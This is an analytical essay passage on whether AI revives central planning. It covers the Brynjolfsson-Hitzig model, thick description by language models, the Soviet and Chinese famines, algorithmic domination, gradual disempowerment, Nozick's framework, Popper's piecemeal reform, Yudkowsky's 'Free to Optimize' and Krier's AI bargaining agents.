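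Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Central ownership may still yield more when λ is below the threshold, for instance if headquarters' own effort is especially valuable. So the formula doesn't prove that a chain with a λ of 3 and a threshold of 12 should leave managers in charge. The chapter gives no estimates of λ or α for any real business, so the figures above only illustrate how the threshold moves. The formula also compares owning everything with owning nothing, while most organisations fall somewhere between. In slides for a workshop talk of the same title, Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) describe knowledge moving gradually to the centre as capacity grows.

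The early evidence offered for this view comes mostly from shops. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies, an American chain, used a system to tell each branch when to mix dough, which varieties to favour and when to hand out free samples. From 1987 Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite, and central staff chose what each store would stock. The four largest American retailers' share of the market rose from under 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent. Much of this happened before modern AI, and mergers and cheap finance may explain part of the rise. The cases also suit central control unusually well, since baking the same biscuit in every town, like growing wheat, takes less local judgement than growing raspberries.

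### From a chain of cafés to a town

The model is about efficiency in firms, and applying it to a town requires several more assumptions. A firm's members can add up its proceeds, but a town would need a similar total that weighs one resident's quieter evenings against another's lost workshop, and residents may not agree on how to weigh them. The parties in the model also choose together, at the outset, who will own what, a choice Tanzanian farmers did not have after 1973.

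Even where a total exists, it can rise while some people lose. A manager who gives up her café also gives up the fallback that gave her bargaining power, so her share may shrink as the chain prospers. While a café hands over an oven to headquarters along with its knowledge, a household might hand over control of the working day or of the children's schooling, which people may want to keep even if someone else would manage it better.

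Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, also has "quibbles" about moving from this model to conclusions about Hayek and command economies. In his published comment, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, his main objection is that knowledge can also move from the centre to local units. Head offices have plenty of unwritten expertise in marketing and supply chains, while many local decisions already follow a manual. AI could give head office's expertise to a café owner, who might then leave the chain. Residents of a town could likewise use AI to forecast traffic and estimate the cost of a rival plan, work that once took a planning department. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this can happen, but they expect the centre to keep its advantage where local units depend heavily on one another. A town's streets, pipes and buses depend on one another, but family meals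 mostly don't.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict that control will move to the centre, but they do not simply recommend it. They warn that concentrated economic power can become political power and weaken people's incentive to acquire skills, and they call for new ideas about preserving human agency. In an earlier version of their abstract, they wrote that AI "shifts" the best place for control. They later changed this to "can shift" and added that choices can still favour local decisions. Hot Air's *Could AI Undermine Hayek's Point About the Limits of Central Planning* (2026) quotes an email in which Brynjolfsson calls the risk of extreme concentration on the current path "very real".

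Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also name limits to their prediction. AI systems may do badly in rare cases because past data contain few examples of such cases. In 2025 people were still better than AI systems at physical tasks such as buttoning a shirt, and often at reading a face or a tone of voice. Signals take time to travel, so a rover on Mars has to act without waiting for Earth. People may also want a human to make some decisions, such as criminal sentences, or may pass laws that require it.

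Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the limits on AI's ability to shrink, since their chapter assumes AI that can do all the cognitive work people can. Anyone who doubts that assumption has reason to expect less decision-making to move to the centre. Delay would seldom matter in a town, because decisions such as setting a bus timetable can wait a second. Rare cases matter more, because many households are unusual in some way, such as having a child who cannot bear crowds or keeping a fast that no other family keeps. People would still want to decide for themselves even if AI handled every such case perfectly.

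### Recording meanings that statistics discard

The café manager's knowledge is useful because it raises sales, but much of what Brasília's planners overlooked concerned meaning, such as what meeting on a street corner meant to residents. In *Meaning Is Not A Metric*, Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025) propose that language models could record such meanings for large numbers of people. They begin from Scott's idea of legibility. A music service can record which songs a listener skips, but not whether she is working or entertaining friends, or whether she likes a song for its words or its beat, so its recommendations cannot take these into account.

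They explain the gap with a distinction from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz. A thin description gives facts or observable behaviour without context, often as a number, while a thick description adds the context that gives the behaviour its meaning. Their example is the Kula ring of the Trobriand Islands, whose people crossed dangerous water in small boats to exchange necklaces and armbands that nobody wore. The objects were marks of achievement and standing, so a record of the trades alone would explain little about why people made the voyages. Gross domestic product is also a thin description, since it includes the purchase of a house but not what the family hoped for in moving there.

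Suppose a planner wants to replace a village well with taps in every kitchen. A thin record would show the litres delivered and the hour saved each day. A thick one might add that the walk to the well was the only time young wives could talk without their mothers-in-law present. The planner might still install the taps, but would know to provide somewhere else for the women to meet.

Kommers and colleagues argue that large organisations have relied on thin descriptions because only trained people could write and interpret thick ones, and no ministry could employ enough anthropologists. Language models can do part of that work. Their most concrete suggestion concerns qualitative coding, which social scientists use to turn text into data. A researcher writes a guide that defines, say, signs of distress, and assistants score each passage from 0 for absent to 3 for strongly present. Each study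 needs its own guide, and writing one takes expertise. Kommers and colleagues want a model to write a guide for each new situation and apply it, while professional coders check a sample of the results.

They set out five requirements for such a system:

- It has to keep the context in which something happened.
- It has to preserve conflicting interpretations.
- It has to combine residents' own accounts with those of outside scholars.
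- It has to keep the question of what something means separate from how much it matters.
- It has to keep up as meanings change.

The second of these is hard to reconcile with planning. Some residents may regard a cemetery as sacred and others as a waste of building land. A system can record both views, but the town still has to decide whether to build there. Scoring passages from 0 to 3 also turns the thick description back into a number. Kommers and colleagues accept that it is an open question whether a system can act on these descriptions without erasing what made them valuable.

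Officials simplify when they record something and again when they act on it. The claim that AI need not simplify as a paper bureaucracy did applies mainly to the first step, because language models help mainly with recording. A court with a thousand pages on a village's grazing customs might still recognise only one owner for each field. The fuller records would help if the court's decisions could be as varied as the customs described, for instance if it could recognise a right to graze between harvest and ploughing.

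An early test suggests that the recording is difficult too. Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation*, gave seven models 567 passages about rituals from 73 cultures and had them mark features that an expert had already coded. They scored the models by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards finding the features that are present without reporting absent ones. The models' average scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.41. The best models scored above 0.6 on features that the texts tend to state outright, such as whether the ritual was a funeral, but below 0.3 on those that call for interpretation, such as participants' discomfort. The task itself is part of the difficulty, since two human coders agreed only moderately on a smaller set of features. Newer models have since replaced those tested, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the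 scores are a poor guide to what AI can do now. The gap between stated and implied meaning is more relevant here, because planners usually missed what was implied.

Kommers and colleagues raise several objections to their own idea. A system might claim to respect every culture while applying one culture's standards, and this bias would be harder to notice than in a crude statistic. Measuring a practice may change it, as people adapt to the categories the system uses. A government could also use the same analysis against its critics. They concede that powerful institutions would probably not use better descriptions well, but argue that a political solution will still need the technology.

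### What the position still has to show

Experiments can partly settle whether AI can obtain the knowledge. Zou (2025), in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, grants that AI strengthens the case for some planning but, like Kiesling, denies that data amount to knowledge. The supply of knowledge also has to last. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, present a model in which accurate personal advice leads people to put less effort into learning. If the advice passes a certain accuracy, the general knowledge that everyone relies on can disappear. This result is theoretical and depends on how readily people stop making the effort. But farmers who follow planting advice for a generation might lose the ability to notice when it has gone wrong.

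Continual revision works only if the feedback is honest, and people have reasons to distort it. A household that wants the bus stop outside its door may exaggerate how much difficulty its members have walking. A contractor paid according to satisfaction scores may pester people for good ratings. Tanzania's official returns included villages that existed only on paper, and reading the returns faster would not have corrected the error.

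Krier suggests a remedy for one such case, in which a developer wants to build and each neighbour could hold out for an inflated price. Each owner privately enters the least they would accept, software turns the figures into a single offer, and everyone receives a common price. Krier reasons that exaggerating would then risk the deal without raising anyone's payment. This is not quite right if every owner must agree, because the common price can't be lower than the highest figure entered, so the owner who entered that figure sets the price. Krier also proposes taxing people on the values they claim, which would make exaggeration expensive. The tax would also be hard on a widow with little money who truly does not want to move.

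Finally, whoever controls the system has to use the knowledge for the residents' benefit. When the Ruvuma villagers explained why they should not grow tobacco, Tanzanian officials overruled them. A system that understood all the villagers' reasons might have persuaded the officials to drop the order, or the officials might have used it to find out which families would give in first.

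## The view that the danger was power over residents, which AI increases

Many of the farmers whom Tanzania's government moved in the 1970s could have told officials that the new site was too dry, but they would still have had to move. People who blame the planners' power think that the farmers' inability to refuse caused most of the harm. Being able to refuse protects residents from a planner's mistakes, and also from plans that contain no mistakes but may not be for the residents' benefit.

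Two of Scott's four conditions for disaster, a state ready to use force and a society too weak to resist, support this view. Knowledge, on the other hand, is useful to any planner, good or bad. Scott compares a state that can see its subjects clearly to a beekeeper with a modern hive. Taking honey from an old straw hive usually meant driving off the bees, and often destroyed the colony. A modern hive is better for the bees because the keeper can inspect the colony and take exactly the honey it doesn't need to survive the winter, but the keeper still decides how much to leave them.

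### What Moscow knew about Ukraine

The economist Daron Acemoglu applied this reasoning to AI in a 2023 column for Project Syndicate. He doubts that AI could do all the computing and data collection that markets do, but argues that even if it could, the power of a central authority would still be a major worry. His example is the famine in Soviet Ukraine in the early 1930s. Acemoglu writes that Stalin "had sufficient information" and did not miscalculate, but used what he knew to take as much grain as possible.

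By the summer of 1932 the Soviet state had organised almost 70 percent of Ukraine's rural households into collective farms, and central planners set grain delivery targets for each region. In *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33*, Markevich, Naumenko and Qian (2024) tested rival explanations of the famine with provincial records from Russia, Ukraine and Belarus. The government had manipulated the harvest figures, so they reconstructed them in two ways, from formerly secret procurement records and from data on weather and geography. They estimated that about seven million people died across the Soviet Union, roughly 40 percent of them in Ukraine. That is about 2.8 million deaths in Ukraine, fewer than the five million Ukrainian deaths in Acemoglu's column.

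Their results mostly fit his account. Ukraine's 1932 harvest was poor but large enough to feed everyone there, and the other republics grew enough to feed themselves. Among provinces with the same harvest, the state took more grain from those with a larger share of ethnic Ukrainians, and more people died there. The size of the harvest made no difference to the number of deaths among provinces with the same share of Ukrainians. Markevich and colleagues calculate that famine deaths in Ukraine would have been 92 percent lower if ethnic Ukrainians had died at the same rate as everyone else.

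How much Stalin knew is less certain. Official harvest figures were exaggerated, so Moscow may not have known exactly how little grain there was. Some historians blame bad weather and see no bias against Ukrainians. Nobody has found an order to starve Ukraine. But news of starvation reached Moscow after the poor harvest of 1931, and the government did not lower its demands. The next year Stalin reduced the targets, but he also sent his closest deputies to collect what was still owed. Better statistics would probably not have changed the minds of officials who had heard that people were starving and went on taking grain.

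China's famine of 1959 to 1961 is a harder case for this view. *Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* traces it partly to a rigid procurement system. The government based each region's deliveries on the harvest it expected, could not adjust them to the actual harvest, and took a larger share from the more productive regions. As a result, death rates were higher in regions that grew more food per person. Between 16.5 and 45 million people died. Faster and more honest harvest reports might have saved many of them, if the government had been willing to act. In Ukraine, though, such reports might have helped officials find more grain to take.

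### High-tech modernism

Henry Farrell, who doubts that language models fit Scott's idea of *techne*, has also written about the power that machine learning gives to those who use it. *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (Farrell and Fourcade, 2023) compares paper bureaucracies with software that learns from data how to sort people. Farrell and Fourcade use the term "high-tech modernism" for the use of such software to organise social, economic and political life. Like Scott's high modernism, it rests on the power to classify people and treat them according to their category.

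Machine learning discards much less information than a ministry did. A form has room for a few broad categories, whereas Netflix places each viewer in one of more than two thousand "microcommunities". A viewer's choices can move her to another group, and the software could in principle create a new group for people like her. Such systems also pick up things that nobody has put into words. Farrell and Fourcade therefore concede much of what the optimists claim about knowledge, but they worry that people often do not know how the software has classified them.

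They explain why this matters using the philosopher Ian Hacking's idea that people respond to the categories others put them in. Suppose an office lists a woman as unemployed. She may come to think of herself that way, or she may object that she is looking after her father and that the form needs a category for carers. If enough people object, officials may change the form. The old planners often ignored such complaints, but residents could at least see what they were complaining about. Software can put the same woman in a group that has no name, record how she responds and move her to another group without her finding out. Its predictions about her improve, but she has no say in how it describes her.

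Farrell and Fourcade illustrate the change with credit in the United States. Until the 1970s, lenders routinely judged applicants by race, sex, marital status or neighbourhood. Redlining, the practice of marking off poor and mostly Black neighbourhoods as bad risks, was visible to anyone who looked at a map. After the law banned such open discrimination, lenders turned to credit scores, which rate each person separately. Scores can still put Black borrowers at a disadvantage, but no line on a map shows it. A rejected applicant learns that her score is too low and can't easily find others rejected for the same reason, so it is harder for them to protest together. Some newer systems use much fainter signals, such as the average battery level of an applicant's phone.

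Borrowers were not necessarily better off with redlining. Its visibility did not stop lenders from doing it, and a family with a steady income on the wrong street could do little about its rating. But borrowers did lose a grievance they could see and share. Something similar could happen in a town where AI books the clinic appointments. If the software learned that people in one district rarely complain, it might give them later appointments, and each patient would see only her own date.

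Some of this secrecy is a legal choice. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, discusses a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime, as long as they were warned about its limitations. COMPAS was a simple statistical model that people could have understood, but its developer claimed it as a trade secret, and the court could not make the company disclose how it worked. A disclosure law could fix a problem like this. It would help less with systems that even their designers don't understand, and Farrell and Fourcade think such systems are already common.

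The economist William Janeway (2023), in *High-Tech Modernism*, thinks society may be fighting back. He points out that Uber and Airbnb failed to override the rules on taxis and hotels, that unions are trying to organise gig workers, and that American regulators have rediscovered antitrust law. He also notes that Farrell and Fourcade seem to have the capitalist West in mind, and that a Chinese or Russian version might look very different. The resistance he describes needs courts, unions and regulators that can act against powerful companies, so it would be weakest where the worst disasters in Scott's account happened.

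### The argument from evasion

Residents of planned places often coped because nobody enforced the whole plan. The labourers who built Brasília were supposed to leave but stayed. A Tanzanian official who reported a village that existed only on paper may have spared some families a move. People can evade a plan only if the authority fails to see what they are doing, or is too slow or short of staff to stop them.

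AI could remove both limits. Suppose Brasília's planners had used software that checked aerial photographs every morning and predicted which labourers meant to send for their families. They could have pulled down each hut before it had a roof, preventing any unplanned settlements. By the planners' own measure the city would have been a success, because every district would have matched their drawings, but the labourers who built it would have had nowhere to live there.

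People who think that AI systems will lack local knowledge expect the systems' designs to fail as the old ones did. According to the argument from evasion, the designs might instead turn out as planned and be worse for residents as a result. If this argument is right, such plans could also do more harm than the old ones did, because people made many of those bearable by ignoring parts of them.

Monitoring could stop open protest too. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) warn in *Gradual Disempowerment* that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and shut it down before it put any pressure on the government. A planner who never faces a protest could sincerely believe that residents are content.

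However, people still find ways around software. *Seeing Like a Data Structure* (Schneier on Security, 2024) mentions Amazon drivers who hang smartphones in trees to trick the system, and songwriters who put a catchy chorus near the start of a song to suit Spotify's algorithm. The drivers show that monitoring leaves gaps, though a company that hears about the phones can start looking for them. The songwriters' example is less hopeful, because they use what they have learned about the algorithm to give it what it rewards.

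Some evasion is also harmful. A landlord who ignores the fire rules and a father who keeps his daughter out of school are both evading a plan. Most people would welcome a system that caught only these two, but whoever runs the system decides whom it catches, and the squatter and the landlord look much the same in a database of broken rules. A gap in enforcement lasts only until someone notices it, so a right to appeal against the plan would protect residents better.

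### Domination and consent

The philosopher Philip Pettit gives a reason to object to this sort of power even if nobody uses it. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) sets out his theory and applies it to algorithms. Pettit asks us to imagine a slave whose kindly master never interferes. The master could interfere on any day he liked, and the slave has to stay in his good graces. Pettit calls this condition domination. The slave would still count as free on a common view of freedom, which Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty, because nobody obstructs him.

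On Pettit's definition, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere in the other's choices at will and with impunity. Interference alone is not domination, and an alcoholic may even thank a friend for locking the drinks cupboard. Pettit's remedy for domination is "antipower", which lets the weaker party hold the stronger one to account. An elected council that moves a bus stop interferes with passengers, but they can complain, sue or vote the councillors out. A company whose AI books every clinic appointment in town might treat all its patients well and still dominate them, if it could send any of them to the back of the queue without answering for it.

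Domination can change how people behave even if the powerful party does nothing. Hamilton describes a man who has to use private browsing while secretly shopping for an engagement ring, because advertisements on other devices might spoil the surprise. Likewise, a resident who knew that an app reported her habits to the health service might stop meeting friends at the pub, even though no doctor had ever mentioned it.

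Some philosophers, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, still define freedom as non-interference. They could ask what residents lose if nobody will ever misuse the power. One answer is that residents cannot be sure of that, because companies and governments can come under new control. Policy can also change under the same leader. Living in the Tanzanian villages was voluntary until 1973, when the president who had set that policy made it compulsory.

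AI might also reduce domination. Hamilton reports an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that algorithms have no will of their own, leave officials less discretion, and lack the biases caused by hunger, pride or a bad mood. A shopkeeper who needs a permit would no longer have to flatter the clerk who issues it. But Sparks and Jayaram say citizens must have equal influence over the people in charge of the algorithm, or it may simply carry out its creators' will. Without that influence, the shopkeeper would still be subject to whoever wrote the rules for permits.

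This condition seems harder to meet if the system is far more capable than the people overseeing it. Rost compares such a system with a central bank, which also has more expertise than the politicians who oversee it. Legislators can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's leaders and eventually replace them. If secrecy weakens one of these checks, the other two still work. Rost argues that with a vastly more capable AI, all three would weaken together, because each relies on people being able to judge the system's work. A legal right to overrule the system would mean little if nobody could tell when to use it, even if the system sincerely tried to do its job. Rost also cites the philosopher David Estlund, who argues that knowing best does not by itself give anyone the right to rule.

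People don't consider surgery domination when the patient agrees to it, knows roughly what will happen, could say no and will be done with it in a few hours. Residents' consent to a designed way of life would mean as much only if they first knew what the system records, what its goals are and who can change them. The people Ramokapane interviewed about smart cities had only a patchy idea of what data such places collect. Systems that keep learning also keep changing, so consent to this year's version does not cover next year's.

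Residents would also need a real alternative. A family that moves to a planned village because the only clinic is there has consented to the village's way of life only in a weak sense. Residents would also need to be able to withdraw, since nobody can know at 25 what they will think of an arrangement at 60. However, some parts of a way of life can't depend on each person's consent. A town cannot run separate traffic lights for residents who did not agree to the system. It has to settle such things collectively, for example by a vote, which can let a majority dominate a minority.

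Children born into a designed way of life never agreed to it, but that alone doesn't condemn the design, because no child chooses where to be born. A fairer requirement is that children learn how other people live and can change or leave their own way of life when they grow up. An AI system that chose their lessons and entertainment could make this difficult, because it would shape the tastes by which they later judged it. Parents also shape their children's tastes, but most children know another adult, such as an aunt or a teacher, who disagrees with their parents.

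### Whether rulers would still need people

Even people without votes or rights have usually had some power over their rulers, because rulers need them. Kulveit and colleagues write that states get chiefly labour, taxes and military service from their citizens, and that states built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse an order to shoot.

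AI could remove each of these needs. If AI systems did most of the work, the state could fund itself by taxing the companies that owned them. Software could handle the administration, and autonomous weapons could replace soldiers, who might refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues think elections might continue but matter less, as politicians came to rely on AI advice too complex for voters to follow. They add that this could happen without anyone planning it, because companies and governments that kept people in charge would lose out to those that did not.

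*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) makes a similar argument from the history of oil. Drago and Laine argue that rentier states, which live mainly on income from a resource rather than on taxing their people's work, have little reason to educate their people or keep them healthy. They argue that states and companies living on income from AI would have even less reason to do so, because AI does not run out.

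Their own examples show that this outcome is not inevitable. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had about the same resource income per person, slightly over $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014, and autocrats ruled both. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Norway did better than either, with an oil fund worth more than $300,000 per person. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI use, goes too far when it says that most citizens of oil states such as Oman live in abject poverty. Its proposed tax would also leave governments dependent on AI income, which is the situation it warns about.

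*The Intelligence Curse* attributes these exceptions to politics. Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil. Rulers in Oman and most other Gulf monarchies built welfare states partly because they feared revolt. Drago and Laine expect AI to weaken that fear, because a government could use it to spot nearly every serious threat, and they conclude that democracy is probably necessary to escape the curse. If they are right, people who already live in working democracies have the best chance of keeping their influence, provided they secure it before their work loses its value.

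Millions of peasants starved in the Ukrainian famine even though the Soviet state needed their labour and its planners meant to leave them enough grain to keep working. A ruler's need for people in general is therefore poor protection for any particular group. Markevich and colleagues also found that farm production recovered long before the population did, and their data suggest that the government sent more tractors to make up for the lost labour. Tractors could do only some of a farm worker's job, but a machine that could do nearly all of it would remove much of a government's economic reason to keep such workers alive.

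The likelihood of this is disputed. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats the collapse of democratic institutions as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome, and thinks that AI might instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The argument also applies more directly to some settlements than to others. In a company town, a mine owner who needs 500 miners has to keep the houses dry and the school open, or the miners will leave. If machines dig the coal, the owner can neglect the houses. The argument has little to do with a council that uses AI to plan its buses, since the council still depends on residents' taxes and votes.

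### Accountable planners and power without a plan

None of this counts against planners whom residents can overrule. Politicians gave way to Brasília's squatters because they wanted the squatters' votes, which Scott credits to Brazil's reasonably competitive politics. A town could give an AI system a narrow task, publish its goals and let an elected council switch it off. Someone who objects only to unaccountable power might consider such a system no worse than a public water board.

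But elections do not protect everyone equally. The American planners who cleared slums in the 1950s worked in a democracy, and the families they displaced were too few or too poor to stop them. Farrell and Fourcade note that democratic governments have often ignored complaints from marginalised groups. An AI system that served the average voter well could make this worse, because the majority would have little reason to listen to the people the system served badly.

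Residents could use AI too. Schneier on Security argues that modern technology "lets us all see like a state". Tenants could compare thousands of repair requests and show that the landlord's software always puts their building last. A neighbourhood group could draft overnight an objection that once took a lawyer a month. For this to work, residents need access to records held by the company or ministry. A rule giving them that access might therefore help them more than a better model would. The rule would also have to protect privacy, or neighbours could start watching one another.

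People who would rather have no plan must also account for the power that some people hold over others without one. Scott admits that local knowledge is often tied to domination, monopoly and exclusion. Most planners face land speculators and landlords who charge extortionate rents, but Brasília's planners could avoid both because the state owned the whole site. Hamilton points out that early feminists such as Mary Wollstonecraft used much the same idea of freedom as Pettit's to attack the power of husbands over wives, which no planner had designed.

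Suppose one family owns the only well in a village. Its neighbours have to vote as it votes and keep quiet when its sons misbehave. A government that drills a public well interferes in village life, takes away the family's income and frees everyone else from having to please it. The villagers are better off, as long as the official who controls the new pump cannot cut off their water for voting the wrong way.

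## The view that AI should set general rules and leave ways of life to people

Some writers take the failures of planned settlements as a warning against blueprints for how people should live. They see less danger in a framework of general rules under which many groups can choose and change their own ways of life, and they think AI could help write a better one. In their view, AI should improve people's lives through shared conditions, as a government does when it drills a public well. The well changes how villagers treat one another, but villagers still decide whom to marry, what to grow and how to spend a feast day.

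### Designing one society or filtering many

The best-known framework of this kind comes from the last chapter of the philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which defends a state that does little more than protect people's rights. To show how much people differ, Nozick lists about three dozen, including Socrates, Moses, Elizabeth Taylor and Bobby Fischer, and asks the reader to imagine them all living in any one utopia that a writer has described in detail. It would have to be rural or urban, devout or not, with or without marriage and private property. Nozick finds it incredible that one set of choices would be best for all of them. With many kinds of community to choose from, more people could live close to the way they want, although few would find a perfect match.

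Nozick then supposes, for the sake of argument, that one kind of society really is best for everybody, and describes two ways of trying to find out what it is like. With a design device, people work out a description of the best society and pattern everything on it. With a filter device, they start with many candidates and reject those that fail. Filtering usually takes less knowledge, just as someone who couldn't design a comfortable chair can still tell when a chair hurts his back.

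A filter can also improve over time. The founders of a new village can copy the nursery from one place and the market from another, and people who have lived somewhere good become harder to please. Founders can also retry an idea that failed earlier if conditions have changed, which biological evolution cannot easily do.

In Nozick's framework, people filter communities by deciding where to live. Any group may draw up a plan and invite others to join. Members who dislike the result leave or try to change it, and a community that cannot keep its members shrinks. Planned settlements are therefore welcome, and Nozick's examples include the kibbutz and the phalanx, a self-contained community that the French socialist Charles Fourier designed in great detail. A community may even ban books or make its members share their income equally, as long as nobody has to join. Under these rules, Tanzania's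 government could have offered farmers places in new villages, but it could not have burned the houses of those who refused.

Brasília had something like a filter by accident. The richer residents who moved out of the planned blocks and the labourers who built their own settlements were rejecting parts of Costa and Niemeyer's design and supplying alternatives to it.

On Nozick's view, an AI system that predicted how each community would turn out could not fully replace such trials. He wrote that people must try ideas out, "not merely" simulate them on a computer, because some ideas appear only when people look back at a pattern that developed without anyone planning it. Simulation could still save people from the worst trials. For example, a program that ruled out village sites without water would have spared many Tanzanian farmers a move.

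Nozick also admits that leaving a community is much harder than not joining it. Someone who has lived there for thirty years has friends there and may have helped to build it. If its leaders then change the rules, telling that person to go elsewhere is a poor answer. Nozick proposes that members sign a contract when they join, under which the community compensates them if it departs from an agreed structure. They could use the money to move. This would help members if they or their lawyers had foreseen the change when the contract was signed.

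### Reform in small steps

The philosopher Karl Popper had attacked blueprints for whole societies a generation earlier, in *The Open Society and Its Enemies*. He proposed "piecemeal social engineering" instead, which China Heritage's *Erewhon & Its Enemies* describes as continual, often minor adjustment in response to what people want. The idea owes much to his account of science. *Science and the Idea of Social Engineering (I)* (Gedutis, 2003) explains that Popper thought an open society resembles science because people in both rely on criticism and are ready to admit mistakes.

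Mistakes are easier to find when a change is small. If a council moves one clinic and more patients miss their appointments, it would naturally suspect the move. If it moves the clinic, the school and the market in the same month, nobody can be sure which move was responsible for any problems that follow. Tanzania's food shortage is similarly hard to explain because the resettlement coincided with drought and low crop prices.

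Popper's reformer usually changes a rule for everyone and waits for complaints. Nozick would let several groups live under different rules at once, so people can compare them and move. AI could help with either method, for instance by spotting the missed appointments sooner or by helping a family learn what life is like in a community they might join.

### Help that leaves the result to the person

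Both philosophers worried about planners who get things wrong, whereas *Free to Optimize* (2009), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, considers an AI that gets things right. Yudkowsky argues that its help could still go too far if people relied on it so heavily that they stopped making an effort, or if the help were so precise that their efforts no longer affected what happened to them.

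His example of the second danger is an AI that predicts a person will make $999,750. Its goal is for the person to have at least $1,000,000, so it gives them $250 and leaves. By one way of counting, the person did 99.975 percent of the work. But if the AI had predicted that the person would earn nothing, it would have given them the whole million. Unless the person would earn more than $1,000,000 on their own, they end up with that amount however hard they work.

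Yudkowsky compares this AI with one that gives a person $1,000,000 at the start and then leaves them alone. The table also includes a middle case, in which the person earns $500,000.

| Earnings | Total if the AI tops them up to $1,000,000 | Total if the AI gives $1,000,000 regardless |
|---|---|---|
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

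If the person earns *e*, the first AI gives $1,000,000 − *e*, so the total is $1,000,000 whatever the person earns. The second gives $1,000,000 regardless of earnings, and each dollar earned adds a dollar to the total. The second gift is 4,000 times as large as the $250, yet it leaves the person with more influence over the outcome.

An obvious reply is that a person who stops working after the first AI has handed over $250 and gone will have only $250. This is true if the AI failed to predict it, but Yudkowsky's AI forecasts accurately, so it would have foreseen the idleness and given more. The argument therefore weakens as forecasts get worse. An AI that is often wrong leaves people more room to affect their own lives, but helps them less reliably.

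Yudkowsky accepts that if the second AI had given the million so that the person would end up with exactly $1,999,750, the gift would constrain the person just as the $250 did. It seems strange that the AI's reasoning should matter when the gift is the same. A commenter on the essay suggested a simpler test: asking what the AI would have done if the person had worked more or less hard. A gift from an AI aiming at $1,999,750 constrains the person because the AI would have given more if the person had been lazier.

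The larger gift is also expensive. For $1,000,000, a town could top up 4,000 people who were each $250 short. Many welfare benefits work like top-ups, shrinking as earnings rise, because governments cannot afford to pay everyone the full amount. A hungry family may care far more about having dinner than about having influenced whether they got it. Yudkowsky's example shows a real drawback of precise help, but that drawback will sometimes be worth accepting.

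He proposes that a powerful AI might give people a world with better rules and then stop intervening. The rules would have to be stable and simple enough for people to use. He compares them to gravity. Engineers need no exception from gravity to build an aeroplane, because they understand how it works and can design for it. Similarly, courts follow precedent because people can plan only if they know how the law will be applied.

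An AI might use its forecasts to give each patient in a town the appointment it judged best for their health. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, it would instead help the town's clinic stay open longer and publish its hours. Patients would sometimes choose badly, but they could see what their choices led to. One commenter worried that improved rules might be too complicated for people to follow. Another answered that the rules need to be comprehensible even if the process that produced them is not. Yudkowsky concedes that existing law doesn't meet this standard, because nobody can know every regulation.

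### Letting AI agents bargain

Neighbours can want incompatible things even when the rules are clear. Krier proposes that AI agents learn what each person wants and settle many such conflicts by bargaining. The idea comes from the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that if bargaining were cheap and easy, a polluter and a neighbour could strike a deal without regulation. But bargaining is rarely cheap, because people have to find one another, agree on terms and make sure that everyone keeps to them. Economists call the costs of these steps transaction costs.

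One of Krier's examples is a developer who wants to put up an ugly building in a residential area. Suppose the site is worth $2 million to the developer and each of forty households would accept the building for $30,000. Paying them all would cost $1.2 million, leaving $800,000 for the two sides to share. But if the meetings and lawyers cost $1 million, there is no deal. Today the matter would go to the planning authority, and the side with more influence would probably win. If AI agents could negotiate for a few dollars, the residents could decide for themselves how much their view is worth. At $30,000 per household, the developer would pay and build. At $60,000, the total would be $2.4 million and the street would stay as it was.

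Blocking the building also harms other people, such as tenants who would have lived there and now face higher rents, but they are too scattered to organise. Krier wants agents to represent them too, and he wants any group that blocks a building to compensate them. But the homeowners would then receive money for agreeing to the building and owe money for refusing, so the price of the view would depend heavily on whose losses the rules count. Krier leaves it to democratic politics to decide who starts with which rights.

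He also distinguishes between matters that people should settle by willingness to pay, such as delivery routes, and matters on which everyone should have an equal vote, such as the character of a neighbourhood. Yet he calls the ugly building "a simple matter of economics". The choice between payment and voting could decide the outcome, because thirty of forty households might vote against the building, while all forty might take the money if several of them were behind on their rent or mortgage.

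Krier's system is also much less stable than Yudkowsky's rules. Noise limits would change with the bids, so a nurse who works nights could not be sure that a quiet street would still be quiet next year. Krier replies that agents could put a price on stability. Property and contract law would stay fixed, parking rules could be renegotiated, and agents would tend to settle on lasting terms because constant bargaining uses computing power.

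He lists several other limits. A court still has to make the developer pay. A government can break its own promises because no higher authority can enforce them. Some dangers, such as a terrorist with a pathogen, are not matters for bargaining. The state therefore keeps a large role in his scheme as "framework guarantor", enforcing contracts and basic rights while agents handle everyday conflicts.

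Readers who commented on the Cosmos Institute site, where the essay appeared, also objected that some transaction costs are useful. A job application that took a whole evening to write used to show real interest, and employers lost that signal when AI made it easy to send hundreds. A neighbour who spends three evenings at planning meetings likewise shows that she cares about the street, but her AI agent could object to everything without any effort from her. Another reader pointed out that people could already put prices on much of this but hate doing so.

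### Viatopia

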